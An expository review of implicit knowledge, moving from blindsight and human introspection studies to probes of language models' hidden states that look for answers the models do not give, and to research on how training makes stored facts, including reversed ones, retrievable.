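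Most researchers think that GY makes these choices without any awareness of what he is looking at. Phillips argues in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that GY has weak and peculiar conscious vision, and a strict criterion for calling it seeing. Azzopardi and Cowey (1998) measured GY's criterion at about 2 when he had to say whether something was there, and at about 0 when he had to choose between two intervals. These are the strict and neutral criteria from the example above.

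GY's reports also depend on the wording of the question. Stoerig and Barth (2001) flashed a bright light at many places in his blind field. He hardly ever responded when told to press a button if he saw something, but he responded over large parts of the same area when told to press it if he was *aware* of something. In another experiment, he knew in advance where a black disc would flash. He was right on 98 and 97 per cent of trials at two locations, reported awareness on 65 and 62 per cent, and said he was "seeing a lot".

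Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that patients are aware of some things in the blind field, especially fast, high-contrast movement. They doubt that this awareness explains the patients' choices, because knowing that something happened doesn't tell a patient which way it moved. They cite a patient who was only guessing in some tasks but still reported awareness on more than half of the trials.

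Their best evidence comes from an experiment by Persaud and colleagues (2011), who showed GY weaker images on his good side so that he was equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials on the good side and 3 per cent on the blind side. He also bet money on his answers. He was as willing to bet high on the blind side as on the good side, so he was not being generally cautious there, but his high bets matched his correct answers less closely there. GY seems to have known that he was doing well overall without being able to tell which of his answers were right.

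Phillips replies that equal scores do not imply equal experiences. A colour-blind driver can use the position of the lamp to read a traffic light as accurately as anyone else, without having the same visual experience. If the blind side gives GY odd experiences, he might reasonably set a stricter criterion for reporting them. Michel and Lau object that this explains little unless Phillips can say what makes the experiences odd, given that they support equally good choices.

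GY's yes-or-no answers about still objects are less sensitive than his forced choices predict, even after the standard correction for the difference between the tasks. Phillips attributes this to a criterion that shifts from trial to trial, which makes sensitivity look lower than it is. Michel and Lau ask why GY's criterion should be unsteady for still objects but steady for moving ones. They suggest that he has no conscious experience of the still objects by which to set it.

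Phillips treats a criterion as a policy for answering, while Michel and Lau think there may also be a *perceptual* criterion, a level of activity in the visual system below which a person experiences nothing, whatever they decide to say. If GY's perceptual criterion is strict, then "I see nothing" is true. His answers alone can't show whether his perceptual criterion or his answering policy is strict, because both produce the same pattern of "yes" and "no". The experiments with different wordings make it hard to maintain that GY is wholly unaware of his blind side, since a new instruction should change his policy but not his perception. But they mostly show that he is aware of *something*, and leave open whether he is aware of the particular features he can choose between.

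### When people explain what they did

People's explanations of why they chose something are harder to check than their reports of whether they saw a flash. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No one gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers suggested it.

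Nisbett and Wilson thought that people answer such questions from common beliefs about what causes what. Their evidence was that people who had only read a description of an experiment tended to name the same causes as its participants. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 would fit this explanation well.

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can accurately report information that passes through their attention if the researcher asks during the task or straight afterwards, and asks what they are thinking rather than why they did something. Someone multiplying 36 by 24 in their head can say "144" aloud as they reach it, but can't describe how they recalled that 4 times 6 is 24, because only the answer reaches their attention. If a researcher asks anyway, or asks much later, the person has to infer what happened. On this account, the shoppers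 answered poorly because they had never been thinking about position.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people know what they are attending to, and Ericsson and Simon allowed that many processes leave nothing to report. They still disagree about how much of ordinary thinking passes through attention. Siegler and Stern's study of the arithmetic shortcut suggests that asking people immediately is not always enough, since most of the children misreported their method at first even though they were questioned right after each problem. Ericsson and Simon could reply that the children were not yet attending to the shortcut, but showing this would require an independent measure of attention.

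### What a mind has to represent

In *A Theory of Implicit and Explicit Knowledge* (1999), Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner try to specify what is missing when knowledge is implicit. They start from a sentence such as "I know that the light moved up", which mentions a holder ("I"), an attitude ("know") and a content ("the light moved up"). A mind may represent all of these or only some, and whatever it leaves out is implicit.

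Suppose a light moves up on GY's blind side. His brain might represent only the property, *up*, without attaching it to anything. That could be enough for him to pick "up" over "down" when he has to choose, but it gives him no grounds for saying anything about the light. If his brain attaches the property to the light, it still has to represent this as a fact about the present rather than something he has imagined or supposed. He could then assert that the light moved up. To tell whether he knows this or is guessing, he also has to represent his own attitude. Dienes and Perner call knowledge fully explicit only when the mind represents the content as a fact and represents itself as knowing it.

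Experimenters commonly test for the attitude by checking whether people do better than chance on answers they call guesses, or whether their confidence is unrelated to their accuracy. If either is true, people have knowledge that they don't recognise as knowledge. GY's bets on his blind side tend towards this pattern. The analysis is useful because it replaces a single line between implicit and explicit knowledge with several steps, and experimenters can test for each one. It does not explain how a brain comes to represent its own knowledge.

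### A network that learns to bet

Axel Cleeremans, Bert Timmermans and Antoine Pasquali built a simple model of how this might happen. Their paper, *Consciousness and Metarepresentation* (2007), responds to Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's complaint that networks do not redescribe what they learn. It adds a second network that reads the first.

The first network learned to name the ten digits from shapes like those on a digital watch. It had a layer of hidden units between its inputs and outputs, whose activity corresponds to a language model's hidden states. The second network received a copy of this activity and placed a high or low bet that the first network's answer was right. Its training rewarded high bets on right answers and low bets on wrong ones, and did not change the first network.

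Cleeremans and colleagues ran the model with the second network learning at an ordinary rate, and again with its learning rate so close to zero that it barely changed. The first network learned the digits equally well in both cases, but the second network learned to bet well only at the ordinary rate. Judging the answers therefore took separate learning from producing them. Cleeremans has since developed this into a general theory that the brain becomes conscious by learning to describe its own activity to itself. Global workspace theory, a better-known rival, ties consciousness to how widely the brain broadcasts information.

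The simulation is modest evidence for so broad a theory. The second network could bet well at the start of training by always betting low, because the first network is nearly always wrong then, and at the end by always betting high. Good bets require reading the hidden units only in between, when the first network gets some digits right and others wrong. The second network is also much like a probe. It shows that a network can be trained to find information about accuracy in another network's hidden units, which is less surprising than a system that starts reading its own hidden units without being told which of its answers were correct. A bet also indicates only how likely an answer is to be right, not how the first network recognises a digit.

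### Skills that outsiders put into words

When experts can't explain a skill, an observer may be able to work it out. Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar tried this in 1987 with people who sort day-old chicks by sex, a job that can take years to learn. With the help of a man who had sorted some 55 million chicks, they found that the sexes often differed in the shape of one small structure, which is rounded in males and flat or hollow in females. They described this in brief written instructions with a diagram.

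People with no experience of sorting chicks looked at 18 photographs, many of them of rare and difficult cases, and were right about 60 per cent of the time. After reading the instructions, they were right 84 per cent of the time. Professional sorters scored 72 per cent on the same photographs, but they normally handle live chicks, so the photographs may have put them at a disadvantage.

Instructions can be good without describing what experts do, but Biederman and Shiffrar had some evidence that theirs did describe it. The correlation between which photographs beginners found hard and which ones professionals found hard rose from 0.21 before the beginners read the instructions to 0.82 afterwards. If beginners and professionals make mistakes on the same chicks, they are probably looking at the same thing.

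*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the outsider. The data are online conversations between maths tutors and children in the first five grades of American schools. Each conversation ends with a child's mistake and is paired with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. Earlier researchers had interviewed four experts and turned what they said into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues showed 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process as a list of steps.

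They then recruited people who had never tutored maths, gave them one of several guides or none, and had each person reply to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for care. People without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts on average, and those with the experts' own guide scored 0.43 below. The gap disappeared for people who used the guide that GPT-4o had drawn from the conversations. A guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations did no better than the experts' guide, so the examples of expert behaviour mattered. Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model, did not produce useful guides even with the examples.

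A model that both writes the guide and marks the results may be biased towards its own preferences. Cho and colleagues checked for this in a related experiment, in which GPT-4o wrote the replies itself. Scoring with another company's model gave similar results, and eight experienced tutors ranked a sample of replies in roughly the same order as GPT-4o had (correlation 0.71).

It is less clear that the guide captures knowledge the experts could not express. Nearly all of its advantage over the experts' guide was in care, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. GPT-4o's guide tells tutors near the start to acknowledge the student's effort, and about 60 per cent of the replies from people who read it opened with something like "Good try". But the experts' guide also lists encouragement, among ten possible strategies, where a beginner could easily overlook it. The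 experts could name encouragement but did not stress it, which is a problem with teaching rather than an inability to say what they know.

When GPT-4o wrote the replies, general advice on correcting students from a college website also did about as well overall as GPT-4o's guide, although replies based on the advice were less useful and more caring. With its own guide, GPT-4o outscored the experts whose thinking the guide was supposed to describe. Cho and colleagues did not test whether the guide predicts what a particular expert will say about a particular mistake, which would be the closest equivalent to Biederman and Shiffrar's comparison of errors.

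## Whether a model's hidden states hold answers it does not give

Researchers can examine the hidden states of an open language model, whereas Biederman and Shiffrar had to infer from the outside what chick sorters look at. Many researchers have reported finding the right answer in a model's hidden states when the model gave a wrong one. Some of these findings have survived better comparisons, but the gap between what the hidden states contain and what the model outputs is now considerably smaller. In the most carefully controlled case, the model's output scores already contained most of the information that the probe found in its hidden states.

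### Comparing a probe with an answer

For a yes-or-no question, the standard linear probe turns a hidden state $h$ into a probability of "yes":

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training the probe sets its weights $w$ and constant $b$. To look for hidden answers, the researcher also asks the model the same questions in words and compares the model's score with the probe's.

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, compared probes of a model's hidden states with the model's own answers on three properties of a user's request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it asks for a change in the world, such as a booking. They trained the probes on 1,600 labelled requests. On 920 new requests, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B got all three properties right 94 per cent of the time. The model itself, given definitions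 and four worked examples, did so 68 per cent of the time. For three other models, the gap was 25 to 38 percentage points.

Choo and colleagues also trained classifiers on the text of the requests alone, and the best scored 86 per cent. A program with no access to Llama can therefore account for 18 of the 26 points, so most of the gap may not be evidence that Llama knows what a request needs but cannot say so. The text classifiers probably did better than Llama's own answers because the categories follow conventions. "Find a hotel" counts as a request for information even if the user means to book one, and such rules are easier to learn from 1,600 examples than from four.

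The remaining eight points are better evidence about the hidden states, and the probes' lead over the text classifiers grows when the wording is misleading. For example, one request mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need for live data, but the number needed is already in the request. On 220 such requests, Llama's probes scored 60 per cent and the best text classifier scored 39 per cent.

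Many studies score probes by AUC (the area under the ROC curve, also written AUROC), which is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" case higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC reflects only sensitivity (how well the scores separate the two kinds of case), whereas the accuracy of a model's answers also depends on its criterion (how strong the evidence must be before it answers "yes"). A high AUC alongside a low accuracy therefore does not by itself show that the model is hiding anything.

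### The case for hidden knowledge

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let four models answer questions freely and trained probes on their hidden states to tell right answers from wrong ones. The probes worked best at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence naming the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, a probe there reached an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the reply. The best method that used only the model's output reached 0.75.

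These probes generalized poorly between tasks that need different skills, which suggests that models have no single signal for truth. Orgad and colleagues also found questions on which a model kept giving a wrong answer even though a probe could identify the right one from its hidden states.

A probe that detects errors may only be detecting doubt, and knowing that an answer is wrong is not the same as knowing the right one. *Inside-Out* therefore compares answers to the same question. It measures knowledge as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer gets the higher score:

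$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{b \in B} \mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\big]$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the sets of right and wrong answers to question $q$, and $S$ scores each answer. The bracket is 1 when the ranking is correct and 0 otherwise. The same measure works for both the model's output probabilities and a probe, since $S$ can use either.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. The candidates for Gemma 2 9B included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Scoring each answer by the probability that the model would write it ranked three pairs correctly, because the model strongly favoured "BMW". Scoring each answer by the probability of "True" when the model was asked whether it was correct ranked five pairs correctly, and the probe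 ranked all eight correctly.

The experimenters sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and added the right answer when the model had not produced it. On average over three models, $K$ was 40 per cent higher with the probe than with the best output-based score. The difference was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. A smaller test on Qwen3-32B, a larger model, gave 12.5 per cent. On 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in any of its 1,000 attempts.

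The probe could not have learned these facts from its own training, because the training and test questions shared no people, products or companies. But it used the hidden states after the model had processed a proposed answer, so it measured whether the model recognised "Volvo Buses" as right. Recognising an answer is easier than producing it, just as people report more of what they know when they get cues, so it is less surprising that a model can recognise an answer it never writes. The fairer comparison is with the model's own true-or-false judgements, which it also makes after processing a proposed answer. These judgements were the strongest output-based scores in every test, and the probe scored higher.

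In practice, using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only slightly, from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. Accuracy would have reached 32.0 per cent if the sampled answers had always included the right one.

Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, had open models complete sentences about economic statistics, such as a US county's unemployment rate. They also fitted a linear model to predict the statistics from the hidden states, and tested it on counties in US states left out of the fitting. For common statistics such as population, the written answers were at least as accurate as the linear model's predictions. For rarer ones, such as the share of mortgages seriously overdue, the linear model ranked the counties much better, while the written answers clustered on a few values.

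This is weak evidence that the hidden states contain the answers. A hidden state might represent only how rich and how rural a county is. The linear model could then learn from a few dozen labelled examples how wealth relates to overdue mortgages, without the language model ever estimating the mortgage figure. For American companies, hidden states from the company's name alone worked as well on most statistics as hidden states from a sentence about the particular statistic, which fits this explanation. Buckmann and colleagues describe what they found as general economic understanding that could inform an estimate.

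### A model that always answers yes

A probe's success does not show where the information is lost on the way to the answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, designed a task to find out. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked it whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed, and the other half differed from a valid conclusion by a single change, such as an added "not" or a swapped name. The model answered YES every time, so it was right half the time.

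The problems used 30 logical structures, each written out for 20 topics. Villuri and colleagues trained a probe on 29 structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested all 30. The probe reached an AUC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 90 per cent.

The logit margin is the model's score for YES minus its score for NO, so a model that has to choose between the two words answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. The margin was above zero on every trial, and its average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so even invalid conclusions got a YES. But the margin tended to be higher for valid conclusions, and it distinguished them from invalid ones fairly well (AUC 0.887) without any training.

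Villuri and colleagues then replaced the cut-off of zero with a number $\tau$, counting the answer as YES only if the margin was above $\tau$. They chose $\tau$ on 29 structures and tested it on the one left out, as they had done with the probe. Accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent, closing more than three-quarters of the gap between the model's answers and the probe. The median margin worked equally well as a cut-off, but using it requires knowing that half of the conclusions are valid.

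Adding four worked examples to the prompt had much the same effect. The average margin fell to almost exactly zero and accuracy rose to 82 per cent, while the order of the trials by margin stayed broadly the same (correlation 0.79). Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90 per cent, but the model may have been working out something new.

The problem occurred across prompts and models. Villuri and colleagues tried 90 combinations of model, wording, answer words and order of options, and accuracy fell steeply as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93). The bias did not come from training the model to please users, because the version without that training already had an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero.

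When a model's answers are no better than chance, this approach distinguishes three cases:

- **Miscalibration:** the margin ranks the cases well, but the cut-off is in the wrong place. Moving the cut-off or adding examples should help.
- **Concealment:** a probe ranks the cases well, but the margin does not. Recovering the answer requires access to the hidden states.
- **Absence:** neither ranks them well, so a linear probe has nothing to recover.

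An invalid conclusion in the logic task may sound odd even without the premises, so a probe could detect it without the model having checked the logic. A probe that read hidden states produced without the premises still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the model had seen them. When the invalid conclusion only swapped the roles of two things, the AUC rose from 0.592 without the premises to 0.915 with them, which is good evidence that the model was checking the conclusion against the premises.

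Villuri and colleagues made a maze task to close the loophole completely. An ant starts at a fixed point and makes a series of moves, and the candidate answer gives its final position. Every wrong position is the right answer to another maze, so the position alone does not show whether the answer is correct. A probe given only the position scored exactly 0.5.

| Model and task | Answers | Margin AUC | Probe AUC |
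|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, logic | 50.0% correct (always YES) | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B, logic | 93.2% correct | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B, logic | 84.8% correct | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, mazes of 2–3 moves | Always YES | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, mazes of 4–6 moves | Always YES | 0.538 | 0.581 |

On the longer mazes, both the margin and the probe were close to chance. This supports the method, since one that found hidden knowledge everywhere would be useless. On the shorter mazes, which the model could partly solve, the gap between the probe and the margin was larger than on any of the logic tests. So the output scores capture nearly everything the probe finds on the logic task, but they may miss more on other tasks.

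The 8B model did worse than the 4B model because it wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 replies. Applying a fitted cut-off to its margin brought its accuracy to 94.2 per cent.

The choice of answer words can also stop a model's answer from matching its judgement. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) reports that when "No" meant an answer was correct, Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts fell to 0.479, about the level of guessing, while those of the larger Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.802. Villuri and colleagues saw a more extreme case when they replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters. With one order of options, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, which means that it separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but attached the wrong letters to them, an error that moving the cut-off cannot fix.

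Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output scores, but that is too strong a claim about *Inside-Out*, which used those scores as its baseline. Its measure also ranks answers to the same question. Adding a constant to every score would not change the ranking, so a misplaced cut-off cannot explain the gap between hidden states and output scores.

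### What the visible text gives away

The yes-or-no task has the advantage that a one-word answer reveals very little. When a model writes longer answers, a probe may succeed by detecting features that are visible in the text. When Villuri and colleagues asked models to write the conclusions themselves, probes seemed able to predict which ones were right, but a classifier using ten visible features of the answer, such as length and completeness, did as well or better. Under strict grading, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.947 for the 4B model, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot.

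Automatic grading worsened the problem. If a program marks an answer correct because it contains certain keywords, anything that tracks those keywords will seem to track correctness. The hidden states may still contain more information than the text does, but this kind of test cannot show it.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states add for someone who already has all the outside information. Their baseline $S^*$ combines the prompt, the answer and its format with the model's output probabilities and its consistency over repeated attempts. The gain from the hidden states $H$ is

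$$\Delta_H = \mathrm{AUROC}(S^* + H) - \mathrm{AUROC}(S^*)$$

In one task, models had to recall the catalogue codes of known cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses. The baseline reached an AUC of 0.971, and adding Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states raised it only to 0.975, although the hidden states alone reached 0.915. In a multiple-choice task, where the baseline was weaker, adding the hidden states raised the AUC from 0.769 to 0.808.

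A gain of 0.004 is small, but the baseline had little room to improve. For Llama, using the hidden states removed about 14 per cent of the baseline's ranking mistakes in the recall task and 17 per cent in the multiple-choice task. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B were almost the same.

The recall baseline also had an advantage unrelated to the model's knowledge. An answer counted as wrong if it contained a code that is not in the catalogue, and the same codes could appear in training and test examples, so a classifier could learn from the labels which codes were fake. The multiple-choice result is a better guide to how much the hidden states add.

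Moreno Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, found that a probe on a model's hidden states at the end of a question could predict whether the model would answer correctly, before it had written anything. The model may have some sense of what it knows, or the probe may only be detecting that some questions are harder than others, which a classifier could learn from the questions themselves.

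Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested this by comparing probes with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, topic and expected difficulty. Some of the 784 questions asked about obscure facts that were probably in the training data, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. For Qwen3-1.7B, hidden states improved the prediction by at most 3 percentage points, which is within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, they improved it by 21 to 25 points on two standard sets of trivia questions, and most of this advantage remained when Kazei applied a probe trained on one set to another.

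Kazei notes that Llama's developers trained it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, which may explain the difference. The reports on the other models describe no similar training. Whatever the cause, a result from one model family does not reliably predict the result for another.

A probe's advantage over a text classifier also depends on how strong the classifier is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a probe on a *looped* language model, which passes its hidden states through the same layers several times. After 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had given an answer, the probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier based on word frequencies. A language model fine-tuned to read the same text did better than the word-frequency classifier,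 and the probe had no advantage over it across questions. The hidden states still carried a signal in comparisons between two answers to the same question.

A stricter control replaces the text-reading classifier with another model's hidden states. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of a different model that had read the same question. The two kinds of probe did about equally well on standard tests, so there was no sign of knowledge private to the model. Ashuach and colleagues suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right. If so, private knowledge could show up only on questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

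### The choice of baseline

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used 50 questions to compute the average difference between a model's hidden states for right and wrong answers. Their method treats this difference as a direction and picks the candidate answer whose hidden state lies furthest along it. On a multiple-choice science test, the method raised Gemma-2-2B's score from 44.4 to 66.5 per cent, and other models gained up to 32 points. They concluded that the hidden states contain more information about correctness than the models use in their outputs.

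The baseline scored each answer by the probability of its text following the question, adjusted for length, so the options never appeared together in the prompt. One can instead show the model all the options with letters, as exams usually do, and score it by the probability it gives each letter. If models do better when they can compare the options, part of the gap may come from how the question was asked rather than from hidden knowledge.

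The method also failed to help when a model had to write the answers itself. Armstrong and colleagues had a model write five answers to each of a set of trivia questions and used the direction to choose among them. Accuracy was 35.3 per cent, compared with 36.0 when the model simply wrote the most likely token at each step. Picking a correct answer whenever the five included one would have given 46.7. They attribute the failure to the format, since the direction came from short, tidy answers and the model wrote longer ones.

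### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Researchers have long worried that a flexible probe can learn the task by itself. They check for this with control tasks, in which they train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does well, it must be memorising. This seems to be a minor problem for the studies of hidden answers. When Villuri and colleagues shuffled the labels within each logical structure, the probe no longer succeeded. Kazei compressed each hidden state to 16 numbers before fitting a probe, which leaves little room for memorising. In Li and colleagues' multiple-choice task on Qwen, a small neural network added less to the baseline than a linear probe did.

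Cues that correlate with truth are a bigger problem. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) report in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, rather than whether what it says is true. If a model wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia, for example, it is drawing on a real association between the two. Hidden states for such errors look much like those for correct answers, so the usual detectors miss them. Errors with no such association are easier to detect. A probe trained on a mixture of both kinds of error could score well without distinguishing true from false. Servedio et al. (2025) add that many earlier studies used artificial true and false statements, so their results may not carry over to text that models write themselves.

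Even when a probe has found the right property, the model may not be using it. Kazei tested this for refusals. On Qwen3-1.7B, a probe outperformed the best classifier based on the question by 7.4 points at predicting whether the model would refuse or make up an answer. Pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction could make every reply open like a refusal, so the direction does affect what the model does. But only about a third of those replies were actual refusals, and making the model begin with the same opening words worked equally often.

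Pushing the hidden states the other way turned most refusals into made-up answers but left correct answers unchanged. Kazei concludes that the direction controls how the model begins its reply, not what it knows. Without the intervention, it would have been easy to mistake the probe's signal for the model's awareness that it didn't know the answer.

Other interventions can turn wrong answers into right ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested questions that a model got wrong both when answering directly and when reasoning step by step. For each question, the experimenters pushed the model's hidden states along a direction computed from its failed reasoning. This corrected the answer on 64 per cent of these questions for Llama 3.1 8B and 70 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B.

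That is stronger evidence than a probe could give, because the model itself produces the answer, but it does not show that the answer was already in the hidden states. On arithmetic problems, the model wrote out the steps after the push, so the push seems to have started the right calculation. If so, the model had an unused ability rather than an answer already in its hidden states.

### How much of the gap survives

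For yes-or-no judgements about logic, very little of the gap remains once a model is moderately large. By 4 billion parameters, the probe outperforms the margin by only about 0.01 in AUC, though it still recovered the right verdict on 63 per cent of the 82 problems that Qwen3-4B got wrong. Li and colleagues tried to detect errors in answers to multiple-choice questions, and found that adding the hidden states removed about a sixth of the ranking mistakes that remained after they had used everything visible from outside the model.

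The gap in *Inside-Out* is the hardest to explain away, because the probe beat the model's own judgements of the same answers. The 40 per cent figure may be too low, since a better probe might find more, as the experimenters point out. But their probe learned from labelled answers and the output-based scores did not, so some of its advantage may come from the labels. A fair test would train one classifier on the same labels using only the text of the answers and the output scores, and another using a different model's hidden states.

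None of these results is a clear case of implicit knowledge, which requires showing both that the model uses the information and that it cannot state it. The always-YES model comes closest to meeting the first condition, since its judgement of each conclusion affects its output scores. But it fails the second, because it answers NO when given four worked examples.

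## How training makes a stored fact available to a question

When a model gets a factual question wrong, it may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it in a way that the question does not trigger. A model keeps what it has learned in its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed. A fact appears in a hidden state only if something in the text triggers it, so the hidden states cannot always show whether the model learned the fact. A fact is *stored* if some text can get the model to produce it, and *retrievable* if a plain question can.

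### Invented biographies

The two failures are much easier to tell apart when we know exactly what text the model was trained on. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, controlled this by inventing 100,000 people and training small models from scratch on their biographies. Each biography had six sentences, giving the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and city of work, in that order. They then trained the models further on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", to teach them how to answer such questions. They tested the models on questions about the other half, whose facts had appeared only in the biographies.

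Trained on one biography per person, the model could recite the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 per cent of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates (33 per cent), which always came straight after the name. A model more than five times as large, with 682 million parameters (adjustable weights), also failed, even after seeing every biography 1,350 times. Restating the same facts in different ways during training greatly improved the model's answers.

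| Biographies for each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li paused the model just before each fact in a biography and used probes to predict the facts still to come. In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe for the employer was right about 2 per cent of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where it was almost always right. The model seemed to retrieve the employer from all the earlier facts together, roughly as "the person with this birthday who went to this university works at Meta", and a question that gives only the name leaves those facts out. In the model trained on five varied biographies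 per person, probes predicted all six facts almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them. When wording and order keep changing, the name is the most reliable clue to the employer, so the model learns to retrieve the employer from the name.

The model trained on single biographies comes close to a clear case of implicit knowledge. The facts guide its predictions, but it fails to answer plain questions about them, even after training in how to answer. This inability is narrow, because the model will name a person's employer when given the start of that person's biography.

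Allen-Zhu and Li found two other remedies besides varied biographies. When they mixed questions in with the biographies from the start, the model answered 86.6 per cent of the test questions, even with only one biography per person. Adding another 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities, with five varied biographies each, raised accuracy on the original people from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent, although the original people's biographies had not changed. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect. The celebrities' biographies apparently taught the model a general way of storing facts about people, which it then applied to everyone.

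### Facts that work in one direction

A model can also store a fact in a way that lets it recall the fact in only one direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When given the description and asked for the name, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. The test is fair only if the reversed statement follows from the original. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B in "A is B" does not guarantee this.

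Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, explain the failure with a proof about a transformer with a single layer. Suppose it learns only facts like "Alice's husband is Bob", which link each wife $a_i$ to a husband $b_i$. If $s(a \mid b)$ is the model's score for $a$ when asked for the wife of $b$, then after training

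$$s(a_i \mid b_i) - s(a_j \mid b_i) = 0 \quad \text{for every other wife } a_j$$

When asked who Bob's wife is, the model gives Alice exactly the same score as every other wife. The model stores the links from husbands to wives in a separate block of its weights, and nothing in the training data raises the right entries in that block above the wrong ones.

Ma and colleagues found that adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" makes the difference positive. These sentences strengthen each person's link to themselves, and because training favours the simplest weights that fit the data, the missing links appear too. Adding the sentences raised a pretrained billion-parameter model's success on reversed questions from near zero to 50 per cent. The proof assumes that the model already represents "wife of" as the exact opposite of "husband of", which a real model would have to learn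 first.

Other remedies change how the model trains. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared ordinary next-word training with methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and train the model to restore them. On reversed questions about facts that had appeared in only one direction, models trained on next-word prediction scored near zero. With the hidden-word methods, BERT-Large (340 million parameters) scored 86.4 per cent on the invented celebrities and Gemma 3 4B scored 45 per cent. Both scores fell to zero when training never hid the celebrity's name, so the model has to be trained to predict the words that answer the reversed question.

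Even then, Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the model probably stores a fact and its reverse as two separate entries, rather than as one it can use in either direction. The hidden states for the two stayed far apart, and a linear probe could not find a consistent step from one to the other.

The reversal curse has weakened since 2023 but has not gone away. According to *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024), more data alone does not remove it, because most facts are rare even in trillions of words. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that reversal failures persist in diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words in any order.

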